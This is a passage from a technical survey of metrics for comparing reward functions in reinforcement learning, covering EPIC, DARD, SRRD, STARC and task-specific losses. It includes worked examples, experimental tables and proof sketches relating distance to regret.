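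For A and B, ERC gives the same distance as EPIC, 0.54, because every episode is a single step. NPEC with squared differences gives √(1 − 0.42²), or about 0.91. It gives a distance of 1 to both unrelated and opposite rewards, while EPIC gives them different distances. In the gridworld, the NPEC distances from one reward to all the others were between 0.98 and 1, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.

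In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. One reward gives 1 near the middle, and another is a shaped version of it, so the correct distance is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001. ERC gave 0.56 because the starting position varied, and NPEC gave 0.58 because its search had not found the closest version. ERC did better than EPIC in one respect. In a task with a hopping robot, EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they were unrelated, while ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction.

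The main experiment used PointMaze, in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data generated with the target reward. One came from regression on the target's values and one from comparisons of trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. They also wrote a reward by hand, Mirage, to make the distances misleadingly small. It equals the target almost everywhere, but it is higher near a spot on the far side of the wall than at the goal.

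They measured each distance to the target on transitions from three sources: a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. The table gives the EPIC distances and the policies' average returns under the target reward (higher returns are better).

| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
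|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the separation held in the maze with the moved wall, where none of them had been trained. The order within the good pair didn't hold. The comparison reward was farther from the target than the regression reward, but it produced a better policy in the new maze, better even than the policy trained on the target itself. Since the target can't be wrong, its worse result must come from how well the training went. With only four learned rewards, the experiment shows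 that EPIC can distinguish a good reward from a useless one, but not that it can rank two good ones.

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the target reward. Both rewards would therefore have passed the kind of evaluation that McKinney and colleagues warn against.

EPIC depended less on the source of transitions than the other distances did. Under NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the target as the comparison reward on the random policy's transitions, but only twice as far on the expert's. The ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 under ERC, and from about 8 to 5 under EPIC.

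EPIC could still fail when coverage was poor. Mirage looked almost perfect on transitions from the random policy and from the expert, because neither went near the misleading spot, and only the mixture of the two revealed the error. When Gleave and colleagues confined the agent to a tiny square away from the goal, the EPIC distance was 0.705 for the regression reward and 0.558 for the worse of the two AIRL rewards. Any method that treats the reward as a black box has this weakness, since it can't detect errors on transitions it never samples.

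### Rewards that EPIC misjudges

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, published two objections that better sampling can't fix. One is that the regret bound scales with the size of the reward. An agent's loss usually matters as a share of the available return, which is the difference between the returns of the best and worst policies. That difference can be tiny even when the reward is enormous.

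Suppose a fair coin toss follows every action, and the reward is 100 for heads and −100 for tails. The target also gives 1 whenever the agent presses a red button, and the substitute gives 1 whenever it presses a blue button. The agent can't influence the coin, so only the buttons matter, and the best policy for the substitute is the worst for the target. But the coin dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.005. With γ = 0.9, an agent that follows this policy loses 10, the most it could lose. The bound allows a loss of 160, so it is correct but too loose to be useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that every environment has pairs of rewards with an arbitrarily small EPIC distance and the greatest possible loss.

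EPIC's result here is defensible only when we don't yet know the environment. EPIC doesn't use the fact that the coin is fair, and in an environment where the buttons controlled the coin, the two rewards would agree on almost everything that mattered.

It doesn't answer the other objection, which concerns rewards that agree in every environment. Suppose there are two states and two actions. One reward is 1 when the agent takes the first action in the first state and stays there, and 0.1 when it takes that action and moves to the second state. The other reward swaps these two numbers, and both rewards are 0 in all other cases. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first action in the first state has a positive average reward under both, so both rank policies by how often they take that action in that state. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, their EPIC distance is about 0.70, nearly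 the same as for unrelated rewards and well above the 0.54 between A and B.

A positive EPIC distance doesn't prove that two rewards could ever lead to different behaviour. Ng and colleagues' converse guarantees only that any change other than shaping and scaling alters the best policy for at least one reward, so such a change may leave the best policy for other rewards the same.

### DARD and impossible transitions

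EPIC needs a reward's value on transitions that never happen, even when the reward ranks policies correctly. This is not a problem if the reward is a formula, but a learned reward is reliable only near its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain nothing like this, so the learned value is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages over many such values.

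Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Let n(s) be the average reward for leaving s by a random action when the model predicts the next state. DARD's canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γn(s′) − n(s) − γq(s, s′),

where q(s, s′) is the average reward for a random action that leads from S′ to S″. Here S′ is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is one that it predicts after s′. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. Averages over the whole environment have become averages over nearby transitions, and the potentials still cancel.

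The last term uses a step from S′ to S″, which may be impossible because the model predicted S″ from s′, not from S′. Drawing S″ from S′ would fix this, but then the potentials would no longer cancel. Wulfe and colleagues argue that the steps DARD uses are at least close to possible ones.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent heads for a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. One of the rewards compared matches the true reward, apart from shaping, on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. Two others were learned by regression, one of them with impossible transitions in its training data, and another was learned from preference comparisons. The table shows each reward's distance to the true reward, computed on a random policy's transitions,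 and the returns of policies trained on each reward.

| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Target | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.6 |
| | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| | Regression, impossible transitions included | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 |
| | Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Target | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
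| | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| | Regression, impossible transitions included | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| | Comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards in Bouncing Balls produced equally good policies, but EPIC gave one a distance of 0.014 and the other 0.690, so the large distance came almost entirely from impossible transitions. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the comparison reward above the regression reward, although its policies earned less than half as much. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 were too close to show that one reward works and the other fails badly.

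The set-up somewhat favoured DARD. Wulfe and colleagues chose the inputs to the learned rewards in Bouncing Balls so that impossible transitions would cause errors. In Reacher, they lengthened the time between states and added a goal reward so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

DARD does badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because it compares each transition with its neighbours and small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. In PointMaze, the DARD distance between a reward learned by regression and the target reward was 0.195 on random transitions, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

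DARD also needs a model of the environment, though a learned one can be good enough. Using a neural network instead of the true model barely changed the distances in Bouncing Balls. In Reacher, on an expert's transitions, it lowered the distance of the regression reward from 0.184 to 0.143, because small errors in the predicted states changed the rewards a lot. The order of the rewards stayed the same.

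### What DARD leaves unproved

Wulfe and colleagues prove that DARD is a pseudometric and that shaping doesn't affect it, but they don't prove a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues worry that a small DARD distance might therefore go with a very large regret, though they have no example. They also note that DARD's canonical form isn't a shaped version of the original reward, since its last term depends on s and s′ together, which potential shaping can't produce. Nobody has shown that the canonical form ranks policies as the original reward does, and canonicalising twice can give a different result from canonicalising once.

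The opposite failure, a large distance with no regret, is also possible. Suppose three states form a loop, and both actions always lead to the next state. Two reward functions are zero on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, the first is 1 for one action and the second is 1 for the other. The agent never receives any reward, so every policy is equally good under both. If we sample all transitions equally, including the impossible ones, and set γ to 0.9, the DARD distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

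This example is a little unfair to DARD, because Wulfe and colleagues take their transitions from actual runs, which would never include an impossible one. On such runs both canonical forms would be zero throughout, and the distance would be undefined. But even when every sampled transition is possible, impossible ones can enter the calculation through the last term of the canonical form. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and the two paths never meet. For a step to the left, S′ may be on the right-hand path while S″ is farther along the left-hand one. The last term then includes the reward for jumping from the right-hand path to the left-hand one.

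### When most transitions are missing

Some datasets contain rewards only for recorded transitions, with no reward function available to compute the rest. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that the recorded transitions may be a small fraction of those possible. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 transitions if the agent can jump from any square to any other, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

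The sampling estimate of EPIC divides by the number of transitions that should be in the sample, so missing transitions distort the averages and some of the shaping remains. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, shaped by random potentials of up to 20. The canonical reward of a transition should not depend on the potentials. Over 1,000 trials, its standard deviation was 0 with every transition present, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

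Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD, starts from DARD's canonical form but replaces the last term with an average over all the recorded transitions. The potentials then no longer cancel, so four more terms remove what is left:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

Here A is a random action, S₁ follows s′ and S₂ follows s. S₃ is any state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ follows S₃. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. Only the last two terms pair states that don't necessarily follow one another, though some of those transitions will be in the data.

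Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much shaping each method can leave behind, relative to the size of the reward. The limit is smallest for SRRD and largest for EPIC. The proof assumes that transitions in the natural direction are almost never missing, and a smaller limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular case. Unlike DARD, SRRD has a regret bound, under which the difference in performance goes to zero as the distance does.

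Nyanhongo and colleagues ran an experiment on 20×20 versions of a gridworld and of Bouncing Balls. They took a reward and a heavily shaped copy of it, sampled transitions from each, and measured the distance between the two, which should be zero. They varied the data from 1 to 2,000 runs of a random policy and averaged the results over 200 trials. SRRD approached zero with the least data, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the data always covered less than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than a correlation without canonicalisation.

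Since the correct answer was always zero, a distance that was zero for every pair of rewards would have passed this test perfectly. The other experiment also required telling different rewards apart. Nyanhongo and colleagues gave several agents distinct behaviours and obtained rewards from each agent's trajectories, some by hand and some by inverse reinforcement learning. They then used a classifier to predict which agent a reward came from, based on the rewards nearest to it. They ran the experiment in seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each.

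SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases, and more accurate than DARD in 24. In StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, it identified 76.5% of the agents correctly, compared with 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for plain correlation. SRRD's lead was usually smaller for rewards from inverse reinforcement learning, which may differ in ways other than potential shaping. In one such case, in Bouncing Balls, DARD was slightly ahead, with 50.8% compared with 49.9% for SRRD.

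These results make SRRD the better choice for a fixed set of recorded transitions, at least for recognising rewards that belong together. Neither experiment trained a policy on one reward and scored it with another, so the results don't show how much an agent would lose at a given SRRD distance.

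## STARC: a distance tied to worst-case regret

EPIC can assign a distance near zero to two rewards even when optimising one gives the worst possible result under the other, and it can assign a large distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Both faults occur because EPIC does not account for the environment's dynamics. DARD does, but it has no guarantee about regret. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics also account for the dynamics, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

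STARC grew out of a workshop paper, *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (2022), in which Jenner, Skalse and Gleave defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. They objected that EPIC and DARD were ad hoc and accounted for only some of the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC is a family of distances, all computed in the same three steps.

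The first step replaces each reward R with a canonical form c(R). The function c must be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by those two changes. EPIC's canonical form removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, so it doesn't qualify.

The second step divides c(R) by its length under any chosen norm, which removes the effect of positive scaling. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it is left unchanged. The third step measures the distance between the two results, using a norm or a measure that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between them.

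Most of the work is in the first step. The most practical canonical form is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. Choose any policy π, and let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π under the reward R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state after action a in state s. V depends on the reward, but π must be the same for every reward in the comparison.

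Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution, because rewards that differ only in that way have the same average. The two V terms remove shaping. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the change in the V terms cancels what the potential adds to the reward.

The earlier hall example, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2 at the start and 6 in the hall, shows the cancellation. If π chooses at random, V is 7 at the start and 10 in the hall under the original reward, and 5 at the start and 4 in the hall under the shaped reward.

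| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Enter the hall | 0 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Finish from the hall | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The canonical reward of an action is how much more the agent would earn by taking it now and then following π than by following π from the start. Finishing from the hall gets 0 because it is the only action available there.

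STARC avoids both of EPIC's failures. In the example with the coin and the two buttons, the coin's contribution averages out, leaving one reward with 0.5 for one button and −0.5 for the other, and the second reward with the signs reversed. EPIC put these rewards 0.005 apart, but their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. In the example where two rewards swap the values 1 and 0.1, the averages differ only by a positive factor, so the STARC distance is 0, compared with 0.70 under EPIC. Rewards on impossible transitions don't affect the STARC distance, because the average covers only next states that can occur.

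Skalse and Abate use a different canonical form, the minimal one, which is the version of R with the smallest L2 length among those that differ from R by shaping and S′-redistribution. It exists, is unique and is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use in their experiments. Half the L2 distance between two normalised canonical forms is a number between 0 and 1.

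For a single choice among three actions, the minimal form subtracts the mean, as EPIC does when all actions are equally likely, so the distance between A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.9, 1, 0) is again 0.54. VAL also gives valid STARC distances, which are 0.54 if π picks actions at random, 0.41 if π always takes the third action, and 0.74 if π always takes the second.

### Estimating the distance from samples

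In a small environment, a computer can work out the distance exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. In a large one, Skalse and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Fix a policy π that is easy to run, such as one that acts at random.
2. Train a neural network to predict V for each reward, without changing π.
3. Sample states, actions and next states, and average R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states to get the canonical rewards.
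4. Use a random sample of canonical rewards to estimate the two lengths, and then the distance.

The sample doesn't have to cover every transition. A length such as L2 depends on the number of entries in the list, but so does the distance, and the two effects cancel. The procedure therefore also works with continuous states, though the theorems assume finitely many states and actions.

The method needs sampled transitions from the environment, but not the transition probabilities. Anyone who can run reinforcement learning has such samples. Unlike EPIC, it requires training a separate value network for each reward. Each network learns the value of one fixed policy, which is usually much easier than finding an optimal policy.

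V has to come from the same environment as the averages. Skalse and colleagues remark in an appendix that it could come from a different one, chosen to make V easy to compute. This works for shaping but not for S′-redistribution. The two rewards for going left in the earlier example have the same average when the attempt succeeds 80% of the time, but very different averages at 79%. If V comes from an environment where the success rate is 79%, the two rewards have different V, and so different canonical forms, although they should have the same one.

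### Policies as points, rewards as directions

A policy's occupancy measure lists the discounted frequency of each transition under that policy. This represents the policy as a point in a space with one dimension per transition. Expected return is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward is a linear function on that space.

The points for all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. In the three-action example, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action, and the polytope is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action, and all the other points are policies that randomise.

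The polytope has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. On a road with twelve states and three actions, a reward function consists of 12 × 3 × 12 = 432 numbers, but if the agent discounts and the run never ends, the polytope has only 12 × 2 = 24 dimensions. Changing the reward along any of the other 408 dimensions adds the same amount to every policy's return. Shaping and S′-redistribution account for these 408 dimensions, and a canonical form removes them.

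The part of a reward that remains is a direction across the polytope, the one in which return rises fastest. Policies with equal return lie on a flat slice perpendicular to this direction. For A, the direction points towards the first corner of the triangle, and the slices are lines parallel to the opposite side. B's direction is 65° from A's. With the minimal canonical form, the STARC distance between two rewards is the sine of half the angle between their directions. It is 0 for rewards that point the same way, 0.71 for rewards at right angles and 1 for opposites.

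The angle matters because an agent that optimises the substitute has no reason to prefer one point in a slice over another. If the target points in the same direction as the substitute, moving within a slice does not change the target return. If their directions differ by an angle θ, moving a distance x within the slice can lower the target return by x sin θ times the length of the target reward. The possible loss therefore depends on the angle and on how far the agent can move before it reaches the edge of the polytope.

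### Soundness and completeness

Skalse's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that requiring a substitute reward that no change of policy can raise while lowering the target reward is too strict to be useful. In a given environment, two rewards meet this requirement only if they order all policies the same way, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Raising any other substitute can lower the target, so the question is by how much.

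Two definitions make this precise, both for a fixed environment (states, actions, transition probabilities, start distribution and discount). As before, R is the target, R̂ the substitute, and J(π; R) the expected return of policy π under R. The range of R is the highest expected return any policy achieves under R minus the lowest.

A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for every target R, every substitute R̂, and every pair of policies for which J(π₂; R̂) ≥ J(π₁; R̂),

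J(π₁; R) − J(π₂; R) ≤ U × (range of R) × d(R, R̂).

The left side is the loss in return under the target reward when an agent switches from π₁ to a policy whose return under the substitute is at least as high. The same U must work for all rewards and all pairs of policies.

A distance d is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every R and R̂, at least one pair of policies with J(π₂; R̂) ≥ J(π₁; R̂) has

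J(π₁; R) − J(π₂; R) ≥ L × (range of R) × d(R, R̂).

The distance must also be zero between two rewards if each of them gives all policies the same return.

If we call the largest such loss, as a share of the range, the worst-case regret, then the two definitions together require

L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d.

A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that EPIC is neither.

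The table shows the minimal version of the distance from A to each of several substitutes. The last column shows the loss if the agent finds the best policy for that substitute.

| Substitute for A | Distance | Worst-case regret | Loss from optimising it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.26 | 50% | 0% |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 100% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
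| B = (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.54 | 100% | 100% |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows the effect of counting every pair of policies. Under the substitute reward, (1, 0.5, 0), always taking the second action returns 0.5, and so does a coin toss between the first and third. Replacing the coin toss with the second action therefore doesn't change the return under the substitute, but it lowers the return under A from 0.5 to 0. An agent that finds the best action under the substitute loses nothing under A, since both rewards are highest for the first action.

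Counting every pair is also why a symmetric distance can track the loss. An agent that fully optimises A loses only 0.1 when B is the target, while an agent that fully optimises B loses 1 when A is the target. But A is indifferent between the second and third actions, and switching from the second to the third lowers the reward under B by 1, so the worst-case regret is 100% in both directions.

A bound that covers every pair of policies is useful when training may stop early, or when training starts from an already good policy and could make it worse. EPIC's original bound covered only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues extend it to every pair, in any environment, but the bound still scales with the size of the target reward rather than its range.

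### Why a small distance limits the loss

The proof of soundness starts from the earlier bound for plain subtraction. If two rewards differ by at most δ per step, any policy's expected return differs between them by at most x = δ/(1 − γ). If π₂ has at least as high an expected return as π₁ under the substitute, then replacing π₁ with π₂ lowers expected return under the target by at most 2x, because the substitute can overstate π₂'s return by at most x and understate π₁'s by at most x.

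The same argument applies to the two rewards after they are canonicalised and normalised. The STARC distance d is the distance between these processed rewards. In a finite environment, any two norms differ by at most a constant factor, so the largest difference δ is at most a constant times d. The loss, judged by the normalised target, is therefore also at most a constant times d.

We now translate this back to the original target. Canonicalising shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between two policies. Normalising divides returns by the length of c(R), so we multiply the loss by that length. The length of c(R) is at most a constant times the range of R, because the range is also a norm on canonical rewards. The range is zero only if every policy has the same return, in which case the canonical reward is zero everywhere.

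This last step fails for EPIC. In the coin example, EPIC's canonical form keeps the 100 and −100, so its length is very large compared with the range. In general, no constant bounds the ratio of length to range.

For a single choice among three actions, with the minimal version of the distance, these steps give U = 3.27. The guarantee for A and B is then a loss of at most 176% of the range, which is uninformative because a loss cannot exceed 100%. The guarantee becomes informative at distances below 0.31. With A as the target, EPIC's bound becomes informative only below about 0.036. The two distances are equal here, so the improvement comes entirely from a tighter argument. In longer tasks U is larger, since the first step contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

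To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues take a ball that fits inside the polytope and pick two policies on opposite sides of it that have equal return under the substitute. The policies' returns under the target differ by an amount that grows with the angle between the two rewards, and that angle is at least a constant times the STARC distance. The constant L is therefore proportional to the ball's diameter, so the proof gives only a tiny L when the polytope is very thin.

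### Unique up to constant factors

Any two sound and complete pseudometrics are equivalent, in the sense that there are positive constants ℓ and u with

ℓ × d₁(R, R̂) ≤ d₂(R, R̂) ≤ u × d₁(R, R̂) for all rewards R and R̂.

In the proof, L₁ × d₁ is at most the worst-case regret because d₁ is complete, and the worst-case regret is at most U₂ × d₂ because d₂ is sound. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the corresponding bound on d₂. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. In a later summary of the paper, Skalse adds that STARC captures similarity "at least for one informative way" of formalising it.

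The theorem doesn't limit the size of the constants, which depend on the environment. Suppose every run starts in an office with probability 0.999 and in a cellar with probability 0.001. In either room the agent presses a left or a right switch, and the run ends. Consider two pairs of rewards:

- In the first pair, the target gives 1 for the left switch in either room. The substitute agrees about the office but gives 1 for the right switch in the cellar.
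- In the second pair, the target gives 1 for the left switch in the office and 100 for the left switch in the cellar. The substitute agrees about the cellar but gives 1 for the right switch in the office.

With VAL, a random policy π and half the L2 distance, the first pair is 0.71 apart and the second is 0.01 apart. Yet the worst-case regret for the first pair is only 0.2% of the range, because the agent is almost never in the cellar. For the second pair, an agent that optimises the substitute loses 91% of the range. This STARC metric is sound and complete, but the upper constant U must be above 90 and the lower constant L below 0.003.

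A different STARC metric does much better here. If we multiply each canonical reward by the probability of being in that room before normalising and measuring, the distances become 0.001 and 0.995. The two metrics rank the pairs in opposite orders, even though they are equivalent under the uniqueness theorem.

The polytope for this environment is a rectangle about a thousand times as long as it is wide. The angle between two rewards does not depend on the polytope's shape, so it predicts regret well only when the polytope is about equally wide in all directions.

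Constant factors matter less in theoretical work, where the question is often whether a small error in one quantity guarantees a small error in another. Skalse and Abate use STARC to study inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the demonstrator. They call a model ε-robust to a kind of error if an algorithm that relies on the model still learns a reward within distance ε of the target reward. Their full definition has three more conditions, which rule out special cases. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

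These guarantees hold only in the environment used to compute the distance. If the transition probabilities change, two rewards that were at distance zero can end up at the maximum distance. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because one can compute the distance in the environment where the agent will be used. That is reasonable if the environment is known and can be sampled, but it doesn't help someone who must judge a reward before knowing where the agent will run.

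### 223 distances in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances predict regret. They generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Each run was equally likely to start in any state. The researchers made most transitions nearly impossible, so each action could lead to about five states on average.

The rewards were random too, and some were mostly zero, scaled up, shifted by a constant or shaped. Two random rewards in so many dimensions are nearly always at right angles, so the researchers also moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. With 16 pairs of rewards per environment, this gave 49,152 comparisons.

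They combined six options for canonicalising, seven for normalising and six ways of measuring distance. The options for canonicalising and normalising each included skipping the step. After leaving out some combinations that didn't converge, they had 223 measures, counting regret itself. Some of the norms weighted each transition by its probability, so that impossible transitions didn't count.

The table shows the correlation with regret. The L2 and L1 columns use the same norm for both normalising and measuring, and the last column gives the best result with any choice of norms.

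| Canonical form | L2 | L1 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, which EPIC and DARD originally used, STARC does clearly better. A correlation of 0.856 accounts for 73% of the variation in regret, and a correlation of 0.778 accounts for 61%. VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

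The STARC metrics' lead is smaller when the other distances ignore impossible transitions. The L2 and L1 columns give every transition equal weight, although EPIC and DARD usually take their transitions from actual runs. With norms that weight transitions by probability, EPIC reaches 0.830 and DARD 0.861. The best result, 0.876, comes from a distance that isn't a STARC metric, which combines this weighting with the version of VAL that removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting may have much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution.

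Normalising matters even more than canonicalising. VAL without normalisation never got above 0.171, whereas normalising without canonicalising reached 0.633. Most of the rewards had been multiplied by a random factor of up to 10, which changes a distance without normalisation but doesn't change regret as a share of the range.

The choice of norm also made a large difference among STARC metrics. The 36 combinations of VAL with a normalisation are all equivalent according to the uniqueness theorem, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, and fifteen did worse than EPIC with L2. VAL with L1 is therefore a good starting point for practical use, at least in environments like these. Every run started in a random state, so the agent visited all states fairly often and the experiment contained nothing like the cellar.

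The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, while the theorems cover every pair of policies. For each pair of rewards, the researchers found the best policy for each, calculated how much it lost under the other reward as a share of the range, and averaged the two losses. For A and B this would give (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, and for A and (1, 0.5, 0) it would give 0. The correlations therefore show how well STARC predicts the loss from full optimisation, which it was not designed to match exactly, and they don't test the bounds.

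### Equivalent rewards in the Reacher task

The other experiment used Reacher, the simulated robot arm, whose state is 11 continuous numbers. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others they had written by hand, so they knew roughly what distances to expect. They used VAL with a random policy, then L2 for both later steps. The scale runs from 0 to 2 because they didn't halve the result, and a right angle gives 1.41.

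| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| The true reward plus a weaker second target | Small | 1.26 |
| A random linear function | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are far off. The estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the estimate adds up absolute values, so every error increases the total. They note that this needn't be a problem for ranking rewards.

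Their explanation fits the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. An estimate of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 53° instead of 0°, and 1.71 to 117° instead of 180°, so the errors seem to move every pair towards a right angle. Separate errors in the two value networks would have this effect, because two long lists of unrelated errors are nearly at right angles to each other. With the discount of 0.99 used here, V can be up to 100 times as large as the reward for one step, so a 1% error in V can be as large as that reward.

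If that is the cause, the ranking is reliable only when the errors are about equally large for all the rewards. A reward whose values are hard to learn would look farther from the target than an equally good one whose values are easy to learn. An estimate of 0.90 alone also can't show whether a learned reward is equivalent to the target or seriously wrong. Estimating the distance between the target and a shaped copy of it, as in the first row, is a partial check because it shows how large an estimate can be when the true distance is zero.

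## Measuring the error a substitute reward causes in a given task

STARC takes the environment into account, but it gives two rewards the same distance whether the substitute is for training an agent or only for comparing two existing policies. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead define a separate distance for each application. If R is the target and R̂ the substitute, d(R̂; R) is the error from using R̂ in place of R in that application, so the order of the arguments matters. Lazzati and Metelli assume a run of H steps without discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H.

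### The planning error

Planning means finding an optimal policy. Its error is

Plan(R̂; R) = J*(R) − min J(π; R),

where J*(R) is the highest expected return under the target, and the minimum covers every policy π that is optimal for R̂. This is regret with a rule for ties: if several policies are optimal for the substitute, the one that does worst under the target counts.

For A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.9, 1, 0), the losses found earlier are Plan(A; B) = 0.1 and Plan(B; A) = 1. EPIC and the minimal version of STARC both give a distance of 0.54 in either direction.

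The planning error is zero exactly when every policy that is optimal for the substitute reward R̂ is also optimal for the target reward R. Multiplying R̂ by a positive number does not change the error, but halving R halves it, because the error is measured in R's units.

### Deploying something other than a reward

In a September 2025 revision, Lazzati and Metelli replaced the distance with a set X of things someone could deploy and a loss L(R, x), which measures how badly x performs if R is the target. For planning, X is the set of all policies, and L(R, π) = J*(R) − J(π; R). The ICLR conference published the work in 2026 as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*.

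The loss is more general than the planning error because it can score a policy directly, whether or not the policy came from a reward. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between the first and second actions. If A is the target, the agent earns 0.5 on average, and its loss is 0.5. No substitute has a planning error of 0.5 when A is the target. The coin toss is optimal only for rewards under which the first two actions tie for best, such as (1, 1, 0). Always taking the second action is then optimal too, so the planning error is 1.

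The earlier distances can still be obtained by specifying what someone would deploy after learning R̂ and computing its loss under R. The table lists Lazzati and Metelli's example applications.

| Application | What one deploys | Loss if R is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in new dynamics p′ | A policy π | J*(R) − J(π; R), with both returns computed under p′ |
| Constrained planning | A policy π with an expected cost of at most k | The highest return of any such policy, minus J(π; R) |
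| Imitating a policy π₀ | A policy π | Absolute difference between J(π₀; R) and J(π; R) |
| Comparing two trajectories | A number x | Absolute difference between x and G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) |
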